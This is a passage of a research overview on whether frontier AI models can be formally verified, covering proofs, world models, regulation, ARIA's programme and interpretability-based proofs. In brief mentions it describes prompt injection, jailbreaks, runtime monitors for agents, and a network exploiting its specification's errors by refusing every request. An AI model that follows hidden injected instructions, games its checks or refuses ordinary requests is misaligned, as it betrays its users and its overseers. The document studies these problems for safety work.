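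Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody can describe the relevant parts of the world in symbols accurately enough to prove things about them. For example, engineers used formal verification on the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. They proved that its design was free of certain errors, but not that the rover would land safely, which also depended on the hardware, the atmosphere and the terrain. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk in Mars missions.

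Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would be even harder, because the world model would have to predict what the resulting virus does in a human body. One of the most advanced simulations by 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, specially simplified cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The model would also need data about the particular body. Hatfield-Dodds says the proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

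Dickson's last objection is that even with a valid proof about a synthesis machine, a buyer can't easily tell whether the machine on the bench is the one the proof describes. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't tell which model is answering, either. Cryptographic verification could solve the problem for the chatbot, but it could not rule out a hidden fault in the synthesis machine's wiring.

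### Replies to the critique

Martinez Suñe replied that Dickson had described the proposal unfairly, because it does not require a failure rate of zero. The specification can set a maximum probability of harm, as in the formula above. This answers the complaint that certainty is impossible, but the calculated probability is still only as accurate as W.

Omohundro replied that physicists already have a complete set of laws for everyday phenomena, and that engineers have reliable approximate models built on them. He added that nobody needs to verify arbitrary systems, because designers can build new ones with proof in mind. Other participants doubted that the laws help much in practice. One argued that somebody who knew only quantum field theory could not predict how water freezes under pressure without experiments to guide the approximations.

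A world model does not have to be exact, however. A proof remains valid if the model allows everything that can really happen, even if it also allows some things that can't. To prove that a drone stays inside a fence, an engineer can assume that the wind blows from any direction at up to 20 metres per second. The proof then holds for any real wind within that limit. Verifiers do the same with neural networks when they replace exact values with ranges.

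The disagreement is mostly about whether such cautious models would help with the gravest risks. A model that treats every unfamiliar DNA sequence as deadly is safe, but it would also stop medical research. One commenter on the proposal author's reply asked how anyone could produce a cautious model of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. Another called the idea of useful cautious models "risible". The drone example suggests that cautious models can work where a few physical quantities matter and engineers know the limits of those quantities. Nobody in the debate has offered a comparable model of persuasion or disease.

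A similar problem arises with software, even though it seems more promising because it is already made of symbols. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, but one participant asked how to specify that it will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server by sending ordinary requests. The specification would have to describe every way the rest of the internet can fail.

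Later work also supports the critics. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) argues that a policy can pass the verifier and still be catastrophic if the world model is wrong about something relevant. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) tested whether language models could write the world models. Of 135 world models of simple strategic games, 134 passed the mechanical checks, but only 28 matched the reference version. The language models tended to invent structure in games, such as an extra level of bidding, and to leave out expected parts of open-ended situations. Such omissions matter because a correct proof won't cover harm to a person missing from the world model.

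Dalrymple's research programme, which the British agency ARIA funds, has also changed course. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), ARIA announced that it would stop investing in specialised AI systems that use its verification tools, because general models had improved so quickly, and would broaden the tools instead. The *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* describes fleets of AI agents using these tools to produce formally verified artifacts. ARIA says its conviction in the original vision is unchanged.

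### Checking what the model produces

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro proposed using neural networks to discover algorithms and write programs, then proving things about those programs rather than about the weights of a frontier model. They wrote that the verified systems of the future would generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models looked "far too messy".

In his 2025 talk, also titled *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark compared this to employing a brilliant engineer. If the engineer invents a better way to fly a rocket to the space station, the space agency asks for the method as code and verifies the code, rather than putting the engineer at the controls. A person writes the specification, the AI writes the program and the proof, and a checker of about 300 lines verifies the proof.

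*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models could do this on 12,504 specifications. The models produced a verified program for 82% of the specifications in Dafny (a language designed for verification), 44% of those in a version of Rust, and 27% of those in Lean. On the easier task of proving existing Dafny programs correct, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. Longer programs have been harder. *Natural Language based Specification and Verification* (2026) cites a test in which models that had verified over 58% of single functions verified only 3.69% of programs composed of several functions.

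These rates should rise as models improve, but the specification can still be wrong. Suppose a programmer asks for code that sorts a list and specifies only that "the output is in ascending order". A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, and the proof will be valid. The programmer also has to require that the output contains the same items as the input. *claimcheck* (Amster and Baker, 2026) looks for such mistakes by having one model translate the formal specification back into English without seeing the original request. A second model then compares the translation with the request. In the sorting example, the translation would not include the requirement to keep the same items. This method can catch many mistakes, but it relies on the judgement of language models, so it doesn't prove that the specification is right.

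The effort of writing specifications also limits how much software people verify, according to *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026). And much of what people ask of a frontier model, such as advice, teaching or a meeting summary, is not a program. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of AI tools for verified software but does not accept them as a substitute for other safety work. He argues that a developer who offered only verified programs could not compete with one who offered a general model.

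### Would narrow proofs have been worth having?

A company that runs a model on its own servers has an easier way to guarantee any property that BEAVER can check. It can run the checking program on every answer and withhold those that fail, as with the forbidden-word filter mentioned earlier. This works for every prompt. The company can also check some comparisons between answers, for example by running a salary model twice with the gendered words swapped.

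Checking the final answer is also safer than relying on the model's written reasoning. Wadhwa and colleagues examined cases where two reasoning models had drafted secure code while thinking. For 22% of these drafts from one model and 49% from the other, BEAVER proved that the final answer had more than a 10% chance of being insecure.

A filter can only withhold a bad answer after the network produces it, whereas a proof about the network could show in advance that it won't produce one. This matters most for agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds that monitoring during operation is the most mature approach and the only one shown to be used in real products, but its guarantees cover only one or a few steps. In one of the studies, blocking most of the unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safe completion of the task. For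 example, if an agent cancels a customer's flight and is then stopped from booking another, it has broken no rule at either step, but the customer is left without a flight.

A proof that synonyms do not change a toxicity filter's output would also be valuable, because people who want to get past the filter will try different wordings. But a filter can be a small network, and a developer can make it verifiable without changing the frontier model behind it.

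The case for proofs about a large model's own weights is strongest when anyone can download the model, because users can then remove a filter. Wadhwa and colleagues give this as their reason for working on such models. Their privacy test shows that even a narrow guarantee would have had some value. They found, with 95% confidence, that each of the five models had more than a 10% chance of revealing one of the Enron addresses in at least 42% of the hostile contexts from which the prompts were drawn. A proof that a model never reveals a listed address would need only the list, not a definition of harm, but it would have to cover every prompt a user might type. No existing method can do that for a model of this size.

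## Did any developer try, and did anyone require it?

At least one company that now builds frontier models tried to make neural networks verifiable. Google's DeepMind had a research group for this by 2018, and researchers still use the interval training that the group published. But the group worked mainly on image classifiers, and no developer is known to have trained a frontier model to be verifiable. Aviation regulators, standards bodies and a British research agency have encouraged proofs about neural networks, but none of them requires them for general-purpose models.

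### DeepMind's verification group

*Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) sets out the aims of DeepMind's seven-member Robust and Verified Deep Learning group. It defines a bug as any behaviour inconsistent with a system's specification. The group searched for such bugs, trained networks to avoid them, and worked on proving that none remained.

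The search for bugs showed that average results can be misleading. DeepMind had trained agents that, on average, found their way through three-dimensional mazes as well as people did. When the researchers searched for mazes that would defeat these agents, they found surprisingly simple ones in which the agents never reached the goal. Such searches took minutes to find failures that random testing would have taken days to find or would have missed.

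For proofs, the group treated verification as an optimisation problem. Let v be the largest amount by which any permitted input violates the property, so that the property holds if v is below zero. Computing v exactly is usually too slow. The group's method uses adjustable numbers λ, called multipliers, to build a function g that is easier to compute and satisfies

g(λ) ≥ v for every permitted choice of λ.

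The verifier adjusts λ to make g(λ) as small as possible. If g(λ) reaches −0.3, then v is at most −0.3 and no permitted input violates the property. If it gets no lower than 0.2, the verifier can't determine whether any permitted input violates the property. The method is therefore sound but incomplete. *A Dual Approach to Verify and Train Deep Networks*, which the group published in 2019, applies the same idea to training.

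Kohli and colleagues wanted verification to go beyond small changes to images and cover properties such as consistency with the laws of physics. They named two obstacles that remain today. Verification methods did not scale easily to modern networks, which could already have hundreds of millions of parameters. Correct behaviour was also often hard to state precisely, so they proposed that systems learn part of their specification from human feedback.

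In an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2019), *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind’s plan to make AI systems robust & reliable*, Kohli said that a limited language is enough to describe what a system should do in a narrow domain. He called it a unique challenge to find a language for specifying a general system, which could in principle work on any problem. He did not regard safety work as a tax on performance, but compared it to a seat belt, which makes little difference on a one-kilometre drive but matters to anyone who plans to drive around the world.

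The group's members gradually took up other subjects. By the time of the interview, Kohli also led DeepMind's science programme, which included its work on protein structure. An abstract for a 2021 talk at Los Alamos National Laboratory describes new verification algorithms developed with DeepMind's team, but says that combining tight bounds with scalability had remained a challenge. That year, Kohli and two other members of the 2019 group, Jonathan Uesato and Po-Sen Huang, took part in a DeepMind study of toxic text from language models. In 2023 Kohli and Sven Gowal introduced SynthID, a watermark for AI-generated images. The researchers may simply have followed large new opportunities in protein structure and language models, so these moves don't show that DeepMind judged verification a failure.

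### Verification in early plans for safe AI

Researchers planning for more general systems also considered verification. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda by Jan Leike, then at DeepMind, and colleagues, proposed training AI systems on a learned model of what their users want. Developers later used a form of this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, to turn language models into assistants such as ChatGPT.

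The same agenda lists formal verification as a way to justify trust in a trained system. Leike and his co-authors hoped to prove, for example, that a system lets people switch it off, and they suggested training models to be "more easily verifiable". They thought it might soon be possible to verify practical systems, because researchers had recently verified networks with over a million parameters.

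Leike and his co-authors also saw a risk in training a network to pass the verifier. If the specification is itself a learned model, the network can learn to exploit the specification's mistakes. For example, if the specification wrongly counts every refusal as harmless, a network that refuses every request, including one for first-aid instructions, would pass with a valid proof. They suggested correcting the specification with user feedback during training.

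Paul Christiano, who according to Filan (2021) went to OpenAI to work on alignment after finishing his doctorate in 2017, also considered the idea. In February 2018, he argued that the complexity of large networks might be manageable if developers could train a model to be easier to verify and wanted to prove only a property that it satisfied by a wide margin. The lack of a specification looked more like a fatal problem at first, but he suggested, among other things, using a slow but trusted model as the specification for a fast one. A proof would then show that the fast model never gives an answer that the slow model would judge catastrophic.

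These proposals came before the largest increases in model size. In 2018 a network with a hundred million parameters was about 100 times the size of the largest one researchers had verified. Today's trillion-parameter models are about 7,000 times the size of VGG-16. Judging by parameter counts, which are only a rough guide to difficulty, verification seems to have fallen further behind even though the networks it could handle grew more than a hundredfold.

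### What developers rely on now

Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, has worked on verification and co-wrote the papers on randomized smoothing and Beta-CROWN. Fortune (2025) reported that he leads a four-person panel at OpenAI that can halt the release of AI systems it finds unsafe. OpenAI therefore has someone in a senior position who knows what certified methods can and can't do.

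Kolter's recent public remarks are mostly about other methods. In *Fireside Chat with Zico Kolter* (2025), he discussed three dangers: outsiders manipulating an AI system, users misusing it, and people losing control of it. He saw a lot of progress against manipulation, and a clear business reason for more, since nobody would use an agent that occasionally leaks a company's data. On misuse, he thought developers' safety frameworks were converging on the same concerns. On loss of control, he said researchers were still relying on "vibes" to judge how much their work reduces the risk. The abstract for another of his talks that year, *Building Safe and Robust AI Systems*, lists methods for resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), making pre-training safer, and preventing unwanted copying of models.

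The demand he describes is for systems that rarely fail, and developers measure how often their systems fail by attacking them. Gray Swan, a security company that Kolter helped to found, offers AI companies automated attacks and attacks by people. According to Latent Space, Anthropic used Gray Swan's automated tool, Shade, to test its models against prompt injection in coding tasks. In these attacks, someone hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as an email or a web page. The published safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also rely mainly on tests of dangerous capabilities and of the safeguards against them.

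Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, describes how this evidence differs from a proof. A developer who relies on tests releases a model if

the share of unsafe answers to a finite set of prompts Q is at most p.

Dalrymple would prefer a guarantee of the form

P(unsafe behaviour | C) ≤ p for every situation C in I,

where I can be an infinite set of situations.

Tests can give a statistical guarantee, but only about cases like those the tester sampled. If 3,000 randomly chosen attacks all fail, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 such attacks would succeed, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 5%. The guarantee doesn't cover kinds of attack that people invent after the model's release.

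No frontier developer entered a tool in the 2026 verification contest. Ladner and colleagues list 13 tools, 12 from universities and public research institutes and one from an unaffiliated researcher. This is weak evidence about what the companies do, since they could work on verification without entering a public contest.

### Did developers reject verifiability or overlook it?

There is good evidence that people inside the companies considered verifiable networks. Kohli's group, Leike and his co-authors, and Christiano all discussed training models for verifiability and wanted more work on it.

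There is much less evidence that a developer considered making a frontier model formally verifiable and decided against it. In the nearest example, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI thought weight-sparse models were unlikely ever to reach the frontier because of the compute they require, but they had built these models so that people could understand them, not to prove things about them.

Dalrymple writes that people commonly consider quantitative safety guarantees impossible or impracticable, because the methods either would not work or would take too long and offer too little compared with using frontier models directly. He does not say who holds this view, and he was arguing for a programme meant to refute it. His account supports the idea that many people in the field had dismissed such guarantees, but it can't establish why any one company chose its designs.

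The designers of the components used in frontier models may never have considered formal verification, since their papers do not give ease of proof as a reason for any design choice. They could have discussed it privately. But a company can employ verification researchers whom the team training its largest model never consults, and that explanation fits the published record better than a deliberate decision to reject verifiability.

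### Aviation

Aviation is an obvious place to look for demand for formal verification, because a manufacturer needs a regulator's approval before it can sell an aircraft. The industry also has experience with proofs. DO-333, a 2011 supplement to its main software standard, describes how developers can use formal methods in place of some tests.

The best-known verified networks come from aviation, but their designers kept them small to save memory rather than to make verification possible. Katz and colleagues explained in 2017 that the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system relied on a table of more than two gigabytes, whose size was a concern for aircraft computers. Other researchers had compressed the table into networks that take up less than three megabytes. The original problem has seven inputs, but the designers trained a separate network for each combination of values of two of them, which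 left five inputs per network. The small size and few inputs later made the networks easier to verify.

European regulators have since taken up formal methods directly. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* (2023) is a joint study by the EU's aviation safety agency and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace. In slides on the project, Cofer (2023) describes its example network, which estimates how much longer a component will last. A useful property for such a network can be very simple, such as that the estimate should not rise if a measured sign of wear increases and nothing else changes.

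Cofer's slides describe formal methods as an "anticipated means of compliance" with several key certification objectives, so a proof would be one way to satisfy the regulator, though not necessarily the only one. The slides also describe the work as positioning Collins as a technology leader, so the manufacturer had a commercial reason to promote proofs. EASA and Collins concluded that the tools needed further development to handle machine-learning models with many inputs.

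According to EASA, its next research project, MLEAP, considered three tasks that need very different networks: drone collision avoidance with ACAS Xu, transcription of air traffic control radio, and inspection of aircraft from images. EASA wants assurance for all three, but speech recognition does not yet have proofs comparable to those for collision avoidance. A collision-avoidance network reads five numbers, whereas a second of speech recorded at a common quality contains 16,000. This suggests that the size of the task matters more than regulatory demand.

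A regulator's demands can still influence design, because a manufacturer that expects to have to justify a network has a reason to keep it small and give it a narrow task. In most countries, the developer of a language model needs no comparable approval before release.

Aviation regulators are still developing their rules for machine learning, and neither Europe's EASA nor America's FAA has made formal verification the only acceptable evidence. EASA has already used some of MLEAP's findings in its guidance and says the findings will also support a rulemaking task on AI. It sets general objectives before it approves applications, while the FAA works from individual applications towards general standards.

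### Standards and law

Fink, Adiego and colleagues write in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* that three international documents recommend formal methods for high-risk systems: ISO/IEC 24029 on the robustness of neural networks, ISO/PAS 8800 on road vehicles, and the technical report ISO/IEC 5469 on functional safety. The second part of ISO/IEC 24029 explains how to use formal methods to assess robustness. Companies can ignore such standards unless a law or contract refers to them.

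The recommended procedure is designed for systems with a precisely defined purpose. A safety engineer identifies the danger, a control engineer turns it into a limit, such as a maximum temperature of 60°C, and a verification specialist writes the limit as a logical formula.

Researchers at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, have verified several properties of a cooling-tower controller in this way. To prove that the controller can produce a fan speed within a given range, for example, they gave the verifier the opposite claim, that the speed always stays outside the range. Any counterexample to that claim is an input that produces a speed within the range. With a frontier model, the procedure would already fail at the control engineer's step, because there is no measurable limit.

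Fink and colleagues note that IEC 61511, the functional safety standard for the process industry, does not cover the use of neural networks in safety systems. A plant operator with a fully verified network would therefore find no guidance there on how to get it approved.

The EU's AI Act does not require proofs. For high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", Article 55 requires evaluations that include adversarial testing, as well as risk reduction, incident reporting and security measures. A developer can satisfy both articles with tests. European standards could add more detailed requirements, because the Act presumes that a company complies if it follows standards the EU has officially recognised. An ISO standard does not gain that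 status automatically.

Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues want the law to go further. In *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, they argue that regulators should require guarantees before companies release machine-learning systems commercially. They accept that verification is expensive, but point out that a developer needs to repeat it only when the model changes. This suits an industrial controller that stays the same for years better than a language model that changes every few months. For models that change often, the researchers suggest incremental methods, which reuse parts of earlier proofs.

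Dolcetti and colleagues also acknowledge that "verified models are not real models", since most verification research concerns simple networks and tasks. Until this changes, a law that required proofs for general-purpose models would in effect ban them, so such a law is unlikely even if legislators value guarantees.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The British research agency ARIA came closest to funding the conversion of a frontier model into a verifiable network. Dalrymple's original plan for its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme was to adapt a powerful model into a network with "high verifiability" that could, for example, help balance an electricity grid. Other models would help experts describe the grid mathematically and would search for proofs, which a small, formally verified program would check.

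Dalrymple gave an example of the kind of specification he had in mind:

P(someone is harmed with the AI in control, but would not have been if it had done nothing) < 10⁻⁴.

The second condition excludes accidents that would have happened anyway. To calculate this probability, the experts' mathematical model has to predict what would happen with and without the AI system's actions.

Dalrymple hoped that the main developers and countries would agree to use frontier AI only in systems with quantitative guarantees if the approach could make advanced AI safe to use within 15 years and provide more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI along the way. He did not expect such systems to match the value of unrestricted AI. On this view, verifiable AI could be worth adopting even if it gave up most of the economic benefits in the meantime, as long as everyone accepted the same restriction.

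ARIA set aside £18 million for the machine-learning part of the programme. It planned to pay up to five teams to prepare full proposals over three and a half months, and then to fund a single non-profit organisation. The main work was scheduled to run from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027, but ARIA cancelled it in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple told ARIA that he would probably have selected no team, because he now expected general-purpose models to develop many of the required abilities without dedicated funding. The cancellation does not show whether a frontier model can be made verifiable, because the main work never began.

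Two other assumptions behind the plan had weakened. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme had started from the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available, but the pace of progress had since proved this false. In *Safeguarded AI*'s new programme thesis, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on the approach has become less likely. Without that agreement, a developer who accepted lower performance in exchange for guarantees could lose customers to competitors who did not.

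In 2026 Nora Ammann replaced Dalrymple as programme director, and he became a technical adviser. ARIA moved the £18 million to tools for mathematical modelling and proof, cancelled the planned second phase of physical applications, and made cybersecurity its first priority. Ammann cites HACMS, an American defence research programme, as evidence that verified software can resist real attacks. Its components, including an operating system core called seL4, withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on systems that included a piloted helicopter.

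ARIA currently funds software, not a verifiable frontier model. It invites teams to use AI to write security-critical components with machine-checked proofs. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate partner then attacks each finished component.

The new thesis still includes neural networks that control physical systems. One approach is to train a second network to compute a number V(x) for each state x. If V is zero at the desired state and positive everywhere else, and the controller's actions always reduce V by enough, the system must settle at the desired state. The verifier can prove this by checking those conditions over the permitted states, without following every possible sequence of events. The contest's drone benchmark requires a similar proof of stability.

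## Can a finished model be made provable after training?

If developers could add proofs to a finished model, they would have had no reason to build it for verifiability. They can already convert some parts of a trained model into a form that is easier to verify. Somani, for example, removed layer normalisation from one with almost no loss of performance. Complexity theory makes it very unlikely that any efficient method can do this for every network. But training gives a model some internal structure that an arbitrary network may lack, and someone who understands that structure might be able to use it in a proof.

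### Proofs from an understanding of the model

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this idea on a very small transformer that outputs the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. It has one layer with a single attention head, vectors of 32 entries, and no feed-forward network or normalisation. They trained 151 versions from different random starting points, which on average gave the right answer for 99.92% of all inputs.

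They set out to prove statements of the form

average accuracy over all inputs ≥ b.

Each proof consists of a calculation that produces b from the model's weights and a mathematical argument that this calculation never overstates the accuracy of any model with this architecture. The calculation makes up nearly all of a proof's length, so the researchers measured length by the number of arithmetic operations.

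The simplest proof runs the model on all 64⁴ inputs, or about 16.8 million. To find a shorter one, the researchers first worked out how the model does its task. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by 1, then copies what it attends to. For the input (12, 40, 38, 7), it puts about 92% of its attention on 40 and most of the rest on 38, so 40 gets the highest score. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Copying is unreliable only for numbers up to about 6, and all four numbers are that small in about one input in 7,000.

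The first shortcut comes from the algebra of attention. As in Feng and Stiller's algorithm, multiplying out the denominator gives each input number x a separate contribution c(x) to the right answer's lead over a given wrong one. Leaving order aside, the right answer wins if

c(12) + c(40) + c(38) + c(7) > 0.

This sum is the average of 2c(12) + c(40) + c(7) and 2c(38) + c(40) + c(7), the sums for the inputs (12, 40, 12, 7) and (38, 40, 38, 7). If the model is right on these two simpler inputs, it is also right on the original. The proof therefore needs to check only combinations of three numbers (the largest, the last and one other), assuming the worst possible order for each. There are at most 64³, or 262,144, such combinations.

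An even shorter proof checks pairs. How much attention a number gets barely depends on which number comes last, so the proof can group all numbers well below the largest and assume the worst case among them. This can make the bound much too pessimistic because it minimizes related quantities separately. Suppose one part of the score is y and another is −y, with y between 0 and 10. Their sum is always 0, but adding their separate minimums gives −10. Gross and colleagues reduced this error by moving the predictable part of one term into the other before taking the minimums.

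| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 99.92% |
| Check triples | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Check pairs | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Check pairs, without moving the predictable part | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Check pairs, with the simplest approximations of other parts | 2 million | 28.3% |

Checking triples instead of every input made the proof about four million times shorter and lowered the proved accuracy by less than five percentage points. So understanding a finished model can make a proof far shorter, but a bound on average accuracy is weaker than a property that holds for every input. With a 95.3% bound, the model could still be wrong on up to 790,000 inputs, and the bound does not identify them.

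### Small errors without a pattern

The shorter proofs lose accuracy because the explanation of the model is only approximately true. The attention scores for all pairs of numbers form a 64-by-64 table. One simple pattern, in which larger numbers get higher scores, is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest. The rest looks like noise and has almost no effect on the answers.

To shorten the proof further, Gross and colleagues tried to simplify each of the matrices that the model multiplies to produce this table. The error in each matrix was small, but they had no explanation of how the errors combine, so the proof had to assume the worst combination. The error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the bound on accuracy became trivial.

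For example, if 10,000 errors of size 0.01 have random signs, they mostly cancel, and their total is typically about 1. Without information about the signs, a proof must allow for a total of 100. In a deep model, each layer can amplify the previous layer's error bound, so the gap widens. The enormous Lipschitz bound of Newhouse and colleagues' language model probably arose in a similar way.

Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors do not build up. They suggest replacing worst-case bounds with estimates of typical behaviour, but this would give up the guarantee that makes a proof valuable.

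The results also suggest that training affects how much can be proved about a model. Among the 151 models, proofs of the same length gave the tightest bounds for those whose attention scores were closest to the single simple pattern. A developer could probably train models to follow such a pattern more closely, but that would again mean building them to be verifiable.

### From toy models to language models

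Later work has used compact proofs largely to test explanations of models. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) examines networks trained to combine elements of a mathematical group, such as adding hours on a clock. It found much structure in these networks that earlier explanations had missed. The paper's explanation gave useful bounds for a large fraction of the networks, and many of the others turned out to work differently. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of a model's mechanism, because a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound and a shorter proof.

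Researchers had to write these proofs by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes a way to automate this. A crosscoder is a second network that learns to describe the values in many layers of a model with one list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A general procedure for turning crosscoders into proofs would then work for any model that has one. If εₗ is the largest possible error of the description at layer l, the proof uses

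εₗ ≤ Kₗεₗ₋₁ + new error at layer l,

where Kₗ limits how much the layer can amplify a change. With K = 10 and a new error of 0.1 at every layer, the bound grows from 0.1 to 1.1, 11.1 and 111.1 over four layers.

The researchers tried the method on a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories. Part of the new error arises when several features affect the same neuron, so they trained the crosscoder to let one feature dominate each neuron, leaving the language model unchanged. The dominant feature's average share rose from 30% to 80%, while the error in reconstructing the model's values rose by about 20%. The method gave meaningful bounds within a single feed-forward layer, but the bounds for the whole model were still too loose to be informative about its performance.

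*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* applies a standard verifier to a similar problem. Researchers often explain a language model by training simpler networks to imitate parts of it and interpreting those networks. The paper bounds the largest difference between parts of GPT-2 and their imitations when someone replaces words with synonyms. The differences grew in later layers. Retraining one imitation with set-based training, the method behind the contest's CORA benchmark, cut its certified difference by about 90%.

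These guarantees cover one layer at a time, over a set of inputs built from sampled examples. To cover the whole model, the paper proposes giving each block a box of permitted inputs and proving that all its outputs fall inside the next block's box. If every block passes, the proofs combine into one. The boxes the verifier can handle are still too small, by a factor of five at GPT-2's sixth layer. One proposed remedy is to retrain blocks of the model.

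Some properties that developers want to prove are also false for the finished model. Replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's prediction of the next token in 21% of cases. Some of these changes may be reasonable, but where a developer wants the prediction to stay the same, no one can prove that it does until further training changes the model.

### Replacing the network

Another option is to prove properties of a simpler substitute for the model. If the substitute's scores never differ from the model's by more than δ, and the substitute's top score always leads by more than 2δ, both must give the same answer. A developer could prove the δ bound once and then use the substitute to prove many properties. But proving that bound for every input requires bounds on the original network, which is the difficulty the substitute was meant to avoid.

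Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove agreement of this kind for image networks. They feed the same input to the full network and to a copy of part of it, called a circuit. They then use the verifier α,β-CROWN to try to prove that the two outputs stay close throughout a continuous region of inputs. Their basic algorithm removes one component at a time from the circuit and leaves it out if the proof still succeeds. Circuits chosen by testing sample inputs could stop agreeing with the full network after extremely small changes to the input, so the proofs detect failures that sampling misses. The experiments used standard vision networks from verification research, not language models.

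The substitute can also be an ordinary program. Suppose a recurrent network reads zeros and ones and reports whether the number of ones is odd. If its internal values always fall into two clusters, and reading a one moves them from one cluster to the other, a program can replace the network by flipping a single bit each time it reads a one. Standard software tools can then verify the program for inputs of any length. Gross and colleagues cite work by Eric Michaud and colleagues that automated the conversion of recurrent networks with only two dimensions into programs. A program that captured everything a language model can do might be as complicated as the model.

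If the extracted program does the job well enough, a developer can use it in place of the network, as Tegmark proposes, without proving that the two agree. This works for tasks that a program can perform, but it does not make the original model provable.

### A transformer as a weighted automaton

A weighted automaton moves between a fixed number of states as it reads or writes symbols, and multiplies a weight at each step. Consider one with two states. In state 1, it writes "a" with probability 0.6 and stays there, writes "b" with probability 0.2 and moves to state 2, or stops with probability 0.2. In state 2, it writes "a" with probability 0.8 and returns to state 1, or stops with probability 0.2. The probability of the text "aba" is

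0.6 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.0192.

The automaton never writes two b's in a row, because state 2 does not allow a "b". This proof holds for texts of every length and requires checking only the list of moves.

In October 2026, Agarwal and colleagues described a way to approximate a transformer by such an automaton. Their construction covers one attention layer. They first show that a recurrent network can compute attention, because attention is a ratio of two sums:

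(v₁eˢ¹ + v₂eˢ² + …) / (eˢ¹ + eˢ² + …),

where sᵢ is the score of token i and vᵢ its value. The network reads the tokens one by one and updates both sums. The scores depend on the last token, so it needs that token's query from the start.

They then make a table with a row for each beginning and a column for each ending, and each cell holds the output for that pair. If every row is a combination of r basic rows, an automaton with r states can reproduce the outputs exactly for sequences up to the chosen length. Otherwise, keeping the r strongest patterns gives an approximation. The table becomes enormous with a normal vocabulary.

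A separate test checks whether a model's texts follow the same distribution as a known automaton's. It is statistical: it compares a sample of the model's texts with the automaton's probabilities, and it can be wrong with a small probability δ. Apart from constant factors, it needs

√k/ε² + (k/log k) × log(1/δ)

samples, where k is the number of possible texts up to a chosen length and ε is the permitted difference between the distributions. With two symbols, texts of up to ten symbols, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 5,300. With 50,000 tokens and texts of at most two tokens, it is about 350 million.

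Even a correct "accept" allows rare failures. Here ε is the sum of the differences in probability over all texts. If ε = 0.01 and the automaton never writes a forbidden sentence, the model could still write it up to once in 200 attempts. The theorem states a sharp cut-off at ε, but the test used in the published proof sketch gives no guarantee for differences between ε/3 and ε. Agarwal and colleagues have not tried the method on real transformers, and they name the exponential growth with text length as the main obstacle.

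### Has AI made proofs cheap enough?

AI has greatly reduced the work of writing verification tools. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe of Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. According to Ladner and colleagues, it scored 2,278.6 points in the 2026 contest, against 2,344.0 for α,β-CROWN, which builds on years of published research. The organisers found no wrong answers from Vibecheck. Bak and Wehbe also worked on nnenum, an older verifier that scored 489.3, but the comparison is not entirely fair because nnenum ran without a graphics processor and entered about half as many benchmarks.

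Vibecheck mostly combines known methods, including zonotopes, adjustable slopes and branch and bound, although its developers think their version of branch and bound may be new. It therefore shows that AI can quickly build a tool nearly as good as the best available, but it doesn't show that AI has overcome the limits of these methods. On the contest's small vision transformers, it proved fewer properties than α,β-CROWN.

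An AI-written verifier may also contain unnoticed errors, and users normally have to trust it when it reports "proved". Ladner and colleagues' longer-term goal is for tools to supply proofs that a separate program can check. It would then matter much less who wrote the verifier.

AI also makes proofs about ordinary software cheaper. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Vaughan, 2026) describes an experiment by Tobias Philipp in which a coding agent wrote 77,700 lines of security software. A proof tool confirmed 49,280 conditions, and human supervision cost 20 to 40 times less than verification by hand. Several critical defects remained despite the proofs. As proofs get cheaper, missing or mistaken specifications make up more of the remaining problem.

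For a system that contains a neural network, AI can help with the proof around the network. Slides from the Topos Institute (2025) give the example of a vehicle whose controller reads two numbers, x and y. The proof that it stays on the road uses ordinary algebra and induction, but relies on one fact about the controller:

|controller(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25 whenever |x| and |y| are at most 3.25.

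An AI system could write the induction, but if the controller is a neural network, someone still has to prove this inequality from its weights. That is manageable for a network with two inputs. A language model has far more, and often there is no such inequality to prove.

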